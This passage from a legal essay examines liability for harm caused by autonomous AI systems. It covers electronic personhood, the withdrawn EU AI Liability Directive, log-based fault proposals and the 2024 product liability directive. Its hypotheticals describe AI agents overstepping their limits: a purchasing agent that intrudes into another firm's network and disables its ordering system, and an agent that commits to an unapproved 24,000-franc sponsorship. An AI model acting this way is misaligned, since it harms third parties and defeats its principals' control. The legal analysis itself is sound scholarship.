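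Escrow accounts and reputation scores help people who deal with the agent but do very little for strangers. The pedestrian in case A never made a contract with the robot, so no escrow account holds money for a broken hip, and lowering the robot's reputation score would not pay the hospital bill. If the retailer had to deposit a cash bond with an independent body before putting a robot on the street, an injured stranger could claim against it, whether or not the risk of losing the deposit made the robot behave more carefully. But the retailer would supply that money, so the arrangement amounts to compulsory insurance with the cash paid up front, and its value to a victim depends on the size of the deposit.

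### Paying victims and protecting machines

People also propose personality for AI systems because the systems might have interests that deserve protection. This question is separate from liability, but the word "person" makes the two easy to confuse. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates, from non-fictional persons, such as human beings, which the law recognises because of what they are. Even where a legislature is said to have made a river a person, they argue, the person is really an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river, and the legislature can abolish that organisation but not the river.

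The liability question needs only the fictional kind of legal personality. If researchers proved that the delivery robot can suffer, that might be a reason to forbid the retailer from mistreating it, but the pedestrian's medical bills would be the same and the robot would be no better able to pay them. A robot with no inner life could pay in full through an insurance policy. The two kinds of personality can even conflict, because a being with interests of its own would have a claim to keep some of its earnings, leaving less to compensate its victims.

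### The two cases under Teubner's design

Teubner's agent status serves victims best, because it keeps an existing business liable and does not depend on a new fund. In case A, the pedestrian would sue the retailer and ask the court to judge the robot's conduct as it would a courier's. A courier who swerves into someone on an open pavement for no apparent reason has probably been careless, and the court need not know what the courier was thinking. It would not need to know why the robot swerved either. The retailer would pay, then try to recover the money from the developers.

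The standard of conduct could still be disputed. A retailer whose robots are safer than couriers will want the court to compare the robot that caused the harm with other good robots, some of which may swerve just as often. Countries with weaker vicarious liability would need a further legal change. In Germany, for example, employers can defend themselves by showing careful selection and supervision, and a retailer could support that defence well with records of passed safety tests.

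The firm's position in Case B improves in a less obvious way, because it might succeed with a claim that requires knowledge or intent. Chopra and White devote a chapter to attributing an artificial agent's knowledge to its principal. Such a rule, combined with Teubner's status, might let a court treat the intrusion as deliberate, and many legal systems protect businesses more readily against deliberate economic harm than against careless harm. The firm would then have a viable claim for the two days of sales it lost when its ordering system was blocked. But success could leave it without the insurance money. Policies commonly exclude wilful acts, as Karnow pointed out, and an insurer would argue that the company cannot claim for an accident after a court has found that it acted deliberately. If the court treated the intrusion as careless, the firm would face the usual obstacles to recovering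 pure economic loss.

Most of the benefit in both cases comes from holding a business liable for its machine's misconduct as it would be for an employee's. Teubner regards limited personality as a precondition for this rule, because there must be someone whose conduct was wrong. A legislature could reach the same result by telling courts to assess the machine's behaviour as if it were a person's, and to hold the business liable if that behaviour would have been wrongful. This liability would still be narrower than the strict liability of a German car keeper, because the retailer would owe nothing to a pedestrian who stepped in front of a robot that was behaving properly.

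## The case against electronic persons

Under Teubner's design, a solvent company is liable for the harm a machine causes. Critics of electronic persons mostly attack a different arrangement, allowed by Parliament's 2017 wording, in which the robot itself owes the damages. Some of their objections concern money and court procedure and would apply however capable the machine was. Others depend on what robots could do at the time and are less convincing now.

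### Legal persons that escaped their debts

The fullest legal critique is *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They agree with supporters that legal personality is a divisible bundle of rights and duties, which the law can confer on almost anything. One of their examples is the United Nations. In 1948 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring a claim against a state. The court said it could, but added that this did not give the UN all the rights of a state. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant conclude that a legislature would have to specify which rights and duties it was giving robots, because a law that merely declared them persons would leave courts unsure which ones they had.

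One objection to electronic persons is that giving an entity a legal right or duty does not ensure that anyone can enforce it. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect, but nature cannot sue, so the constitution lets anyone in the country sue on its behalf. In 2011, private citizens used this provision to win a case against the provincial government of Loja over a road that was damaging a watershed. Duties also need a means of enforcement. A robot's duty to compensate a pedestrian for a broken hip is worth nothing unless the pedestrian can sue the robot and the robot has money to pay.

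International organisations have failed on both accountability and funding. The UN has funds, but it took more than fifty years to become clear that it could be responsible for its own breaches, and there is still no reliable procedure for suing such a body. The International Tin Council, which a group of states used to try to corner the world tin market, borrowed heavily and became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors turned to the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that the debts were the Council's alone. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant call the UN "fully-financed but unaccountable" and the Council "accountable but empty", although the Council was hardly accountable either, since the creditors could not sue it in England.

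They expect the same outcome for electronic persons. The law could require a robot's creator to fund an account for it, but the money could run out, and a court cannot usefully jail a robot or make it apologize.

These precedents are a stronger argument against careless drafting than against legal personhood for machines. Ecuador settled the question of who may sue in its constitution. A legislature could likewise appoint a representative for every robot and require liability insurance, which is harder to drain than a bank balance. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant concede that very careful planning might produce something workable. But each of these repairs relies on a human being or a company to pay or speak for the robot, which raises the question of what purpose the electronic person serves.

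### A formality or a cap

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. It reasoned that legal personality that carried only duties would be useless, because a defendant needs assets to pay compensation. The experts considered a driverless car that was liable in place of its operator. Someone would have to fund the car or pay its insurance premiums, and it was unclear who. If the money fell short, victims would pursue whoever benefited from the car, trying to pierce an "electronic veil" as creditors try to reach the owners behind a company. If the car could pay as much as victims receive under existing rules, its personality would be "a mere formality".

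The experts also thought that the law can generally attribute the risks of even fully autonomous technology to existing persons. Where it cannot, they preferred new laws directed at individuals. They recommended strict liability for operators of the more dangerous systems.

Their argument is convincing about the amount of money but leaves out the cost of getting it, which would be lower if victims could sue a single insured robot. Karnow's registry would bring the same saving without creating a person, as would a rule making one business liable for all the harm. The experts' complaint that a robot's funds would amount to a cap on liability is weaker, because legislators often cap strict liability too. However, legislators set those caps themselves, whereas a robot's owner might set its cap by choosing how much money to give it.

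Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the expert group's "radical exclusion of electronic personhood". The exclusion was narrower than that phrase suggests, since the group found no need for legal personality "currently" and took no position on matters outside liability, such as whether an AI system could sit on a company's board.

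### Robots as liability shields

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant worry most about people who would use robots to avoid paying for harm. If only the robot is liable, anyone planning a legally risky activity has a reason to let a robot carry it out. Courts can sometimes hold the people who benefit from a legal person liable for what it owes, but the creditors of the International Tin Council found no rule that allowed this. Where such rules exist, judges seldom use them. The American scholars Easterbrook and Fischel compared the practice to lightning, "rare, severe, and unprincipled". The practice may not work at all for a robot that nobody has instructed since its launch.

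Kate Darling, an expert in robot ethics, told Gizmodo that electronic personhood would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. She added that cats also make autonomous decisions, but nobody holds them liable. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, expects developers shielded by electronic personhood to take more risks and release products without checking them properly. She also notes that a victim would nearly always prefer to sue the developer, which will have more money than it has set aside for its AI system.

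Supporters can answer that businesses can already limit their liability. The retailer in case A could put its robots in a subsidiary that owns little else, and the pedestrian would face much the same difficulty. This is a good answer to the claim that electronic persons would introduce a new kind of abuse, but it gives little reason to add another way to limit liability. A subsidiary at least has to meet the disclosure rules for companies, while the 2017 resolution included no comparable requirement for a robot's owner, only the option of a registration number.

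The objection is decisive if the robot's liability replaces that of the people behind it, which Parliament did not rule out. It has little force if the robot's liability is added to theirs, and none against Teubner's version. Kalantry describes a California law that blocks one version of the shield by barring defendants sued over harm done by AI from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### The open letter of 2018

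Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, argued against electronic persons in a study and an open letter. Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned the study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), which she finished while the draft resolution still mentioned rights for robots. She wrote the letter to the Commission in March 2018, and Gizmodo reported 156 signatories from 14 countries. The number rose to 162 by mid-April, and RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), written by a new signatory, reported 257 by 8 June.

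The signatories wanted European rules for robots but thought Parliament had started from the mistaken belief that liability for autonomous robots would be impossible to prove. They blamed this belief on science fiction, sensational press announcements and "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. The roboticist Alan Winfield had made a similar point when he called personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist" in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017).

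The letter then rejects three models for a robot's legal status. The signatories argued that robots with the same legal personality as human beings would acquire rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with human rights. Nevejans's study gives the examples of a farm robot that demands leave and a care robot that refuses to look after an elderly patient without a salary. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that the argument was circular, since it amounted to claiming that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights. The argument also does not apply to the text that Parliament adopted, because the committee had removed the reference to rights. As Bryson, Diamantis and Grant insist, legal personality is divisible, so a robot could have a duty to pay damages without a right to annual leave.

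The signatories rejected the company model because a company has human beings behind it to represent and direct it, and a robot does not. Nevejans had argued more fully that an electronic person would be needlessly elaborate if a human stood behind it and impossible if none did, because "a mere machine" could not act in legal life by itself. But companies show that a separate legal person with a human representative can be useful. The claim that robots have nobody directing them is also hard to reconcile with the signatories' claim that Parliament had exaggerated how autonomous robots were. In 2018 practically every robot had an owner who could have represented it.

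Under the trust model, a human trustee would manage the robot. In the full text published in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories object that trusts are complex, need specialised skills, would not settle who is liable, and would still leave a human being responsible in the last resort. A victim would not see that last point as a drawback. The objection about liability is sounder, because a trust holds and manages money but does not determine when that money is owed to an injured stranger.

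Delvaux replied on 13 April. *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* (Hansens, 2018) reports her as saying that the experts had read only part of her report, which surprised her because some of them had contributed to the preparatory work. She added that Parliament had asked only for a study of the implications, and that she herself preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. Her reply describes the resolution accurately, but it also meant that the idea's best-known sponsor did not favour it.

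### Objections that have aged, and some that have grown

The charge that Parliament overrated robots was fair in 2018 but is much weaker now. Nevejans doubted that, within the 10 to 15 years Parliament had in view, a robot could take part in legal life without a human controlling it. That period has begun, and companies in 2026 deploy agents that find a supplier, agree a price and place the order without a person approving each step. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant worried about who would conduct a robot's defence in court. Better software eases that worry too, though a judge would still want somebody to sanction if the defence was dishonest.

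The signatories rejected electronic persons partly on the ground that robots were more predictable than Parliament supposed. Their conclusion still holds even though that premise no longer does, because the law can make the deployer of even a wholly unpredictable robot strictly liable. Better machines therefore do not by themselves create a need for a new defendant.

It is also unsettled which systems would qualify as electronic persons. At a seminar in Utrecht, legal scholars discussed the European Parliament's definition of autonomy as the ability to take decisions without external control. RENFORCE Blog's account of the seminar observes that this definition could fit even the Game of Life, a simple program in which squares on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules. Sybe de Vries, one of the participants, questioned whether the EU had the power to make robots legal persons at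 all.

The financial objections have become stronger, mainly because software is easy to copy. Bryson now puts this at the centre of her case in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026), writing that anything that can be manufactured and quickly replicated would become "just a vector of power for capital" if given responsibility. Suppose the company in case B runs a thousand copies of its purchasing agent, each a separate legal person with £10,000. If one copy does £1 million of damage, the injured firm can collect only £10,000, although the copies hold £10 million between them. The law could treat all the copies as one person, but that person would then closely resemble the company that runs them.

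Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that the "swarm-like nature" of the most advanced systems makes them increasingly poor candidates for personhood of the human kind. Their concern is consciousness, but an injured firm faces a more practical problem, because it must work out which member of the swarm to sue. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot at least knows what did the damage, because the robot has one body.

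### Whether people want to punish machines

Another objection is that punishing a machine achieves nothing, because it cannot suffer or feel shame. *'Hard AI Crime'* (2024) partly answers this by arguing that some advanced agents could plausibly satisfy both the physical and mental elements of a crime, although they would still lack the culpability on which criminal law traditionally rests. Compensation does not depend on whether a machine can suffer or be culpable, but a legal status that conflicted with the public's sense of justice might not last.

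Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, tested public attitudes on 3,315 US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read about a harmful act in medicine or war. The actor was an AI program, a robot or a human being, and was either supervised or completely autonomous. Participants then rated the actor on four-point scales, with these averages:

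| | AI programs and robots | Human beings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserved punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of the act | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish machines, though less than humans, even while believing that the machines barely knew what they were doing. On five-point scales with a neutral midpoint of zero, they doubted that punishment would deter the machine (−0.75) or serve as retribution (−0.89), although they thought the machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They also opposed letting it own assets (−0.96), which it would need to compensate anyone. A replication with 244 demographically representative participants gave similar results. However, many participants assigned machines no punishment at all, and the medical and military settings are not much like a collision on a pavement.

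An earlier experiment suggests that some of this opposition is shallow. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 online users about 11 possible rights for future machines. Respondents rejected ten, including the rights to hold assets and to sue and be sued, and supported only protection from cruelty. After a few minutes' reading, they became less hostile to all ten. Examples of non-human entities that already have legal rights changed their views the most.

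Making machines legal persons might also obscure the responsibility of the people behind them. Participants in the 2021 experiment also rated the people and companies around the machine. They judged the manufacturer and other associates more responsible when the machine was completely autonomous than when somebody supervised it, and only the supervisor's share fell. This is some evidence that people can blame both a machine and its maker, but participants might have answered differently if they had been told that the machine was a legal person with its own duty to pay.

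### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have already barred AI from legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts Tennessee as the fourth. Tennessee's bill passed the state senate by 26 votes to 6 and the house by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), and the governor signed it the same month. Other states have considered more detailed bills. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would define AI systems in law as "non-sentient entities" and bar them from being anyone's spouse. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a law in Kentucky to prevent anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability.

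Some lawmakers share Bryson's fear that companies would use AI persons to evade responsibility, but others object for reasons largely unrelated to compensation. Tammy Nichols, a legislator in Idaho, told Kalantry that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator, "not algorithms". A sponsor in Utah argued that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". Kalantry also opposes AI personhood but finds this reasoning inconsistent, because both states recognise companies as persons and exempt them from their bans.

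*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) objects that laws denying AI legal personhood are premature and close the question permanently. The second objection is overstated, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. The more immediate problem for victims is that a ban removes a possible defendant without making anyone else liable. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot in Idaho would still have to prove carelessness or a defect.

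The exceptions for companies may also leave a way around the bans. A program in charge of one of Bayern's memberless companies would not need to be a person itself, because the company already is one. Hoel and Aguirre discuss such "machine corporations" and recommend, among other measures, registration and control by natural persons. Under such rules, the victim would have a human being to look for, but would be compensated for the broken hip only if that person was liable and had the money.

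## Keeping fault liability and making it easier to prove: the AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed to keep fault liability for harm caused by AI and make fault easier to prove. Supporters think it unfair to hold someone liable who took every reasonable precaution. They also expect fault liability to encourage precautions, since a careful business owes nothing. They want to make fault easier to prove because the defendant usually holds the logs, test records and training data that would reveal carelessness, and the victim cannot see them.

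The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as the AI Liability Directive, aimed to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technology. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions, which it called "the least interventionist tool". It decided against reversing the burden of proof, which would have required defendants to show they had taken care, because it feared the added risk would hold back innovation. In the 233 responses to its public consultation, citizens, consumer groups and academics strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, but most of the businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. Easier proof had more support among businesses, particularly small ones.

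### What the directive would have changed

A directive obliges member states to change their own laws. The AI Liability Directive would have covered only non-contractual claims based on fault, and states could have kept any rules more favourable to victims. Much of it relied on the AI Act, the EU's safety regulation for AI, which became law in 2024. Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and policing. In the 2022 texts, the "provider" is roughly the developer and the "user" is the deployer.

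EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* reproduces the articles. Under Article 3, someone who suspected that a high-risk system had harmed them could ask its provider or user for evidence. If refused, they could seek a court order, even before suing. The applicant would have to present enough facts to make a claim for damages plausible. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and would have to take trade secrets into account. A third party would have to hand over evidence only if the claimant had first made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

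If a defendant defied a court order to disclose evidence during a lawsuit, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. For example, a deployer that withheld its monitoring records would have to show that it had monitored the system properly. Refusing the victim's initial private request for evidence would not trigger this presumption.

Article 4 dealt with causation, which the Commission split into two links. The defendant's fault must lead to something the AI system did or failed to do (its "output"), and the output must lead to the damage. The court would presume the link between fault and output on three conditions:

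- the claimant had proved a fault, or the court had presumed one under Article 3, and the fault breached a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred;
- the circumstances made it reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output;
- the claimant had proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

The Commission gave the example of a duty to keep a system within a certain area. If the damage happened outside that area, a court could reasonably think that the breach had influenced the system's output. A provider's failure to file documents with an authority would not alone justify that inference. The defendant could always try to rebut the presumption.

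Victims of high-risk systems would have had more help than others:

| | High-risk systems | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered disclosure, and presumed breach if the defendant defies the order | available | not available |
| Provider's faults that count | five failures under the AI Act, concerning training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and corrective action | any breach of a duty meant to prevent the damage |
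| Presumption that the fault caused the output | applies unless the defendant shows that the claimant can reasonably obtain the necessary evidence and expertise | applies only if the court finds the link excessively difficult to prove |

The deployer of a high-risk system could trigger the presumption by ignoring the instructions for use or feeding it irrelevant data. The presumption would not apply to a private person who only switched on a system and let it run.

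Article 5 postponed the question of strict liability. About seven years after the directive entered into force, the Commission would have reviewed whether operators of certain systems should be liable without fault and whether they needed insurance. It explained that the systems most likely to endanger the general public were not yet widely on the market.

### Case B, step by step

In case B, the company's purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the firm whose ordering system it disabled could not use Article 3 to obtain the agent's logs and would have to rely on national procedure. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which collects comments from fourteen governments, shows how much these procedures vary. Swedish courts can order anyone to produce a document that is likely to matter as evidence, whereas Belgium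 has no procedure for obtaining evidence before a lawsuit.

The firm would next have to prove that the company was at fault. It could argue that a careful company would have restricted the networks its agent could enter. But the duty breached must be directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred, here lost sales. The Commission left the question of which losses count to national law, so the claim would fail at this step in a country that does not protect strangers against pure economic loss.

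The presumption might help the firm where the fault was unrestricted network access. This resembles the Commission's example of a system working outside its permitted area, so a court could find it reasonably likely that the fault influenced the intrusion. The firm would also have to persuade the court that the link was excessively difficult to prove, which would be harder if the company had handed over complete logs. It would still have to prove how many sales it lost and that the intrusion, rather than a failure of its own, disabled the ordering system. The company could then try to rebut the presumption by showing that the agent would have got in despite ordinary restrictions.

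The directive would therefore have made one step of the firm's claim easier, but the claim is most likely to fail at a different step.

### Objections from governments, scholars and industry

Belgium similarly complained that victims in general would get help with only part of causation and would still have to prove everything else. The Netherlands thought the conditions would leave Dutch claimants worse off than before. It gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The AI may have failed to recognise the chair, or it may have recognised it but the steering was broken. The claimant would have to prove that the AI was the cause before benefiting from the presumption.

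Disclosure might not have been enough either. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) explains why an expert would struggle to prove a fault or defect even with the defendant's documentation, training data and logs. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) objects that Article 3 did not extend to source code or audit logs, so courts would have checked whether a company had complied with the AI Act instead of finding out what its algorithm did. The objection is too harsh about logs, since the Commission's recitals refer to the logging duties in the AI Act. The point about compliance is fair, but a supporter of fault liability can accept it, because fault concerns what people did. A court does not need to understand the model to establish that a company skipped a required test.

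A more serious gap was that the directive excluded cases in which a person caused the harm by acting on AI advice. The Commission reasoned that a victim could trace such harm to a human act in the usual way. Belgium, quoting the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, replied that companies could avoid the directive by having employees rubber-stamp the machine's output. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), thinks courts could have closed the gap by borrowing from an EU judgment on credit scoring to hold that a decision substantially shaped by an AI system falls outside the exclusion.

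The proposal's complexity was easier to fix, and in October 2024 Hungary, then holding the rotating presidency, offered a much shorter Article 4 in the Council of the EU's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024). The new draft removed the distinction between high-risk and other systems and the test of excessive difficulty. Claimants would still have had to prove a fault and prove that the system's output gave rise to the damage. The draft addressed several Dutch and Belgian objections, but other governments wanted less help for claimants. Italy would accept a presumption only if it did not become strict liability in disguise, and Sweden, whose courts weigh evidence freely, wanted the presumption rules removed.

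Industry groups argued that the directive duplicated product liability law, which the EU had just extended to software. MedTech Europe (2025), in a joint industry statement, wanted to see the new product rules working before anyone added to them. The two laws do overlap for physical injuries, such as a pedestrian's broken hip. But Frattone points out that the product rules do not cover pure financial loss, damage to commercially used property or violations of personality rights. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the directive, thought that enough "loopholes" remained to justify continuing, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Insurance Europe, which represents insurers, replied that nobody had shown these other losses would be central to future AI claims. Agents like the one in case B weaken that reply because they make purely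 financial harm more likely than it was in 2022. However, the directive would not have made such losses recoverable where national law excludes them.

National rules would also have continued to differ on what counts as fault, which losses a victim can recover and how certain the proof must be. Insurance Europe expected claimants to keep choosing the most favourable country. The Commission had wanted rules that would fit into 27 legal systems "without friction", and had estimated that they would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market in 2025, largely by reducing fragmentation and uncertainty. That estimate is hard to believe if a company still needed advice on tort law in every country.

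The objection matters less for victims, because a minimum right to evidence is useful to them even if the rest of the law varies. However, the Czech government saw a danger that special fault rules for AI might overshadow existing strict liability rules that served victims better.

### The 2024 impact study

Parliament's legal affairs committee asked for a second assessment of the proposal. *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024) found that the Commission had not explored all the options and had cut short its cost-benefit analysis of strict liability. It recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability. A regulation applies directly in every member state, and covering all software would avoid disputes about whether a program counts as AI.

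MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* describes the detailed suggestions. Anyone who caused harm with a system banned by the AI Act would be strictly liable, or would face presumptions of fault and causation that they could not rebut. A new "high-impact" category would include general-purpose AI, so a developer's failure to evaluate its model or reduce systemic risks could trigger the presumption of causation. Claimants who were not competitors could obtain evidence after showing only that they suffered damage and that an AI system was involved. Defendants would have to present this evidence in a form non-experts could understand.

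These changes would have helped the firm in case B considerably. It could have obtained the agent's logs, unless the court regarded the firm as a competitor, and it might have had a claim against the developer of the underlying model. It would still have needed a national law that allows compensation for lost sales.

MediaLaws doubted that courts could apply the excessive-difficulty test to ordinary software, because the test depends on features of AI such as autonomy and opacity. It also criticized the study for listing the benefits and risks of strict liability without saying how to balance them. Denmark treated the study as a reason for caution, arguing that wider coverage would push makers of lower-risk systems to pay for safeguards designed for high-risk ones.

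### The withdrawal and its causes

Negotiations had paused until the AI Act was adopted. At a meeting in May 2024, most member states expressed major reservations about resuming them, according to France. *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that at another meeting that November, France, Italy and Denmark were "particularly vocal in trying to kill the file". Parliament was divided too. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reported that Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative drafting the internal market committee's opinion, had announced his "rejection of the text".

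A six-week stakeholder consultation opened on 3 February 2025. Eight days later the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"* reports that on 20 May the internal market committee adopted an opinion, by 32 votes to 15, calling the directive premature. The committee also objected that the Commission had relied on hypothetical scenarios without market data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*. The withdrawal became official with a notice in the Official Journal dated 6 October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, but calls to revive the proposal followed in 2026.

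Voss blamed lobbying, telling the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that big technology firms were terrified of being accountable for harm and that the Commission had "caved". Others suspected American pressure, because the announcement coincided with an AI summit in Paris at which Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation and met Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* reports that Tiemo Wölken, a German socialist, sued the Commission for documents about the decision. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that member states would have applied the rules differently. Dropping the directive also fit the Commission's wider campaign to simplify digital law.

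The best supported explanation for the withdrawal is opposition among member states, which began months before the summit. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* acknowledges American and industry pressure but describes the directive as "always on shaky ground". Belgium and the Netherlands objected partly because victims would get too little, which lobbying by technology firms does not explain well. But deadlock alone does not explain the timing. The Council had a simplified draft to discuss, Poland was interested in continuing during its presidency, and Parliament's final vote was a year away. The simplification campaign probably made the Commission less willing to wait. Wölken's lawsuit may reveal whether the meeting with Vance also mattered.

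### Two fault-based proposals for agents

Two 2026 proposals, both based mainly on American law, would help courts find human fault behind an agent's actions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people act together through shared plans. An agent does not share a plan in the full human sense, but users delegate to it as if it did. Yao proposes that courts read the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool calls and approvals, to find where the agent departed from what its user had authorised.

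In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent pursued this goal by agreeing to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, which he had never approved. Yao compares him to a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability could instead fall on a developer or deployer that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

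Yao proposes a different rule for agents that replace the user's goal with a new one. If a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm, for example, its developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. The proposal is therefore only partly fault-based.

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. The agent would have to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, disclose uncertainty, check regularly that it was still pursuing the user's goals, and keep tamper-evident logs. If the logs were missing, a court could draw an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof, much as under Article 3.

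In case B, the log would probably show that the agent committed the intrusion to find cheaper suppliers, an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. Because the intrusion affected a third party, the agent should have asked first. The firm could prove fault by pointing to the missing confirmation step, which is much easier than explaining the model's behaviour. The comparison with contractors is less convincing, because a company that never looked at its agent's methods would resemble the innocent client more closely than a company that supervised those methods. Yao partly answers this by making the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy it knowingly granted and whether it ignored warning signs.

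*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using an AI system's conduct as evidence of the culpability of the people behind it. A court would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved would help the court divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. The AI system would remain property, without legal personality.

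Their opening example resembles case B. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The request was lawful and general, so it does not show that the user intended infringement. Mukherjee and Chang would look for culpability in how people designed and deployed the agent.

Safety architecture is good evidence of fault, because people decide which networks a purchasing agent may enter and when it must stop. The agent's predictions are weaker evidence. A log might record that the agent predicted the ordering system would fail, but this does not prove that anyone at the company or the developer expected it. A court would need a separate reason to attribute the agent's prediction to them.

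Both proposals also depend on the victim getting the records. American claimants can usually demand them through pre-trial discovery, but in much of Europe they are harder to get. Article 3 would have made this easier for high-risk systems, but it was withdrawn with the rest of the directive.

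## Treating autonomous systems as products

The industry groups that opposed the AI Liability Directive thought product liability law already covered most of what the directive would do. On this view, an autonomous system is a manufactured product, however its actions are determined. The business that designed, tested and sold it should be liable for its defects, as a kettle maker is for a defective kettle. A court then does not have to determine who was careless or whether a robot can be a person. The maker can also improve the design after an accident and spread the cost of compensation over the price of every unit.

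European law has taken this approach since the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985). Member states must apply its replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), from 9 December 2026. Both texts justify themselves in almost the same words, calling liability without fault the "sole means" of sharing out the risks of modern technology fairly. But the new one changes most of the rules that matter to someone harmed by an autonomous system:

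| | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | not mentioned | a product, on a device or in the cloud |
| Defects that arise after sale | producer not liable | manufacturer liable if the cause is software or a missing safety update within its control |
| Evidence | no rule on disclosure | defendant must disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible |
| Proof of defect and causation | claimant proves both | claimant proves both, with the help of rebuttable presumptions |
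| Damaged property | private goods, with a threshold of 500 ECU (the forerunner of the euro) | anything not used exclusively for work, with no threshold |
| Lost data | not mentioned | covered unless used for work |
| Cap on liability | states could cap injury claims from one defect, at 70 million ECU or more | no caps |

### Who counts as the manufacturer

The 1985 definition of a product covers movable things and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether a program was a movable thing. American courts still face a similar question. The new EU definition includes software, and under a recital, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information is still not a product, so nobody is liable under these rules for the contents of an e-book. Chatbots will make this distinction harder to apply. A system that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine is a product, but its developer can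 argue that the recommendation is information.

As in 1985, a business that puts its own brand on someone else's product and presents itself as the maker is liable as the maker. A business that builds a product for its own use is now also treated as the maker. Previously, a producer could escape liability by showing that it had never put the product into circulation, but now the first commercial use is enough. A retailer that built its own delivery robots would therefore be their manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), writing as a small software maker in Austria, reasons in *Neue Produkthaftung* that desktop tools built purely for the maker's own use never reach the market. That may be too optimistic if the maker uses them in a business.

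In case A, where the retailer bought its robots, the manufacturer is the business that built them. The developer of the robots' AI model is a component manufacturer, and is also liable if a defect in the model made the robot defective. If both are liable, the pedestrian can claim the whole sum from either. The model developer is not liable if it proves that the defect was due to the robot's design or the builder's instructions.

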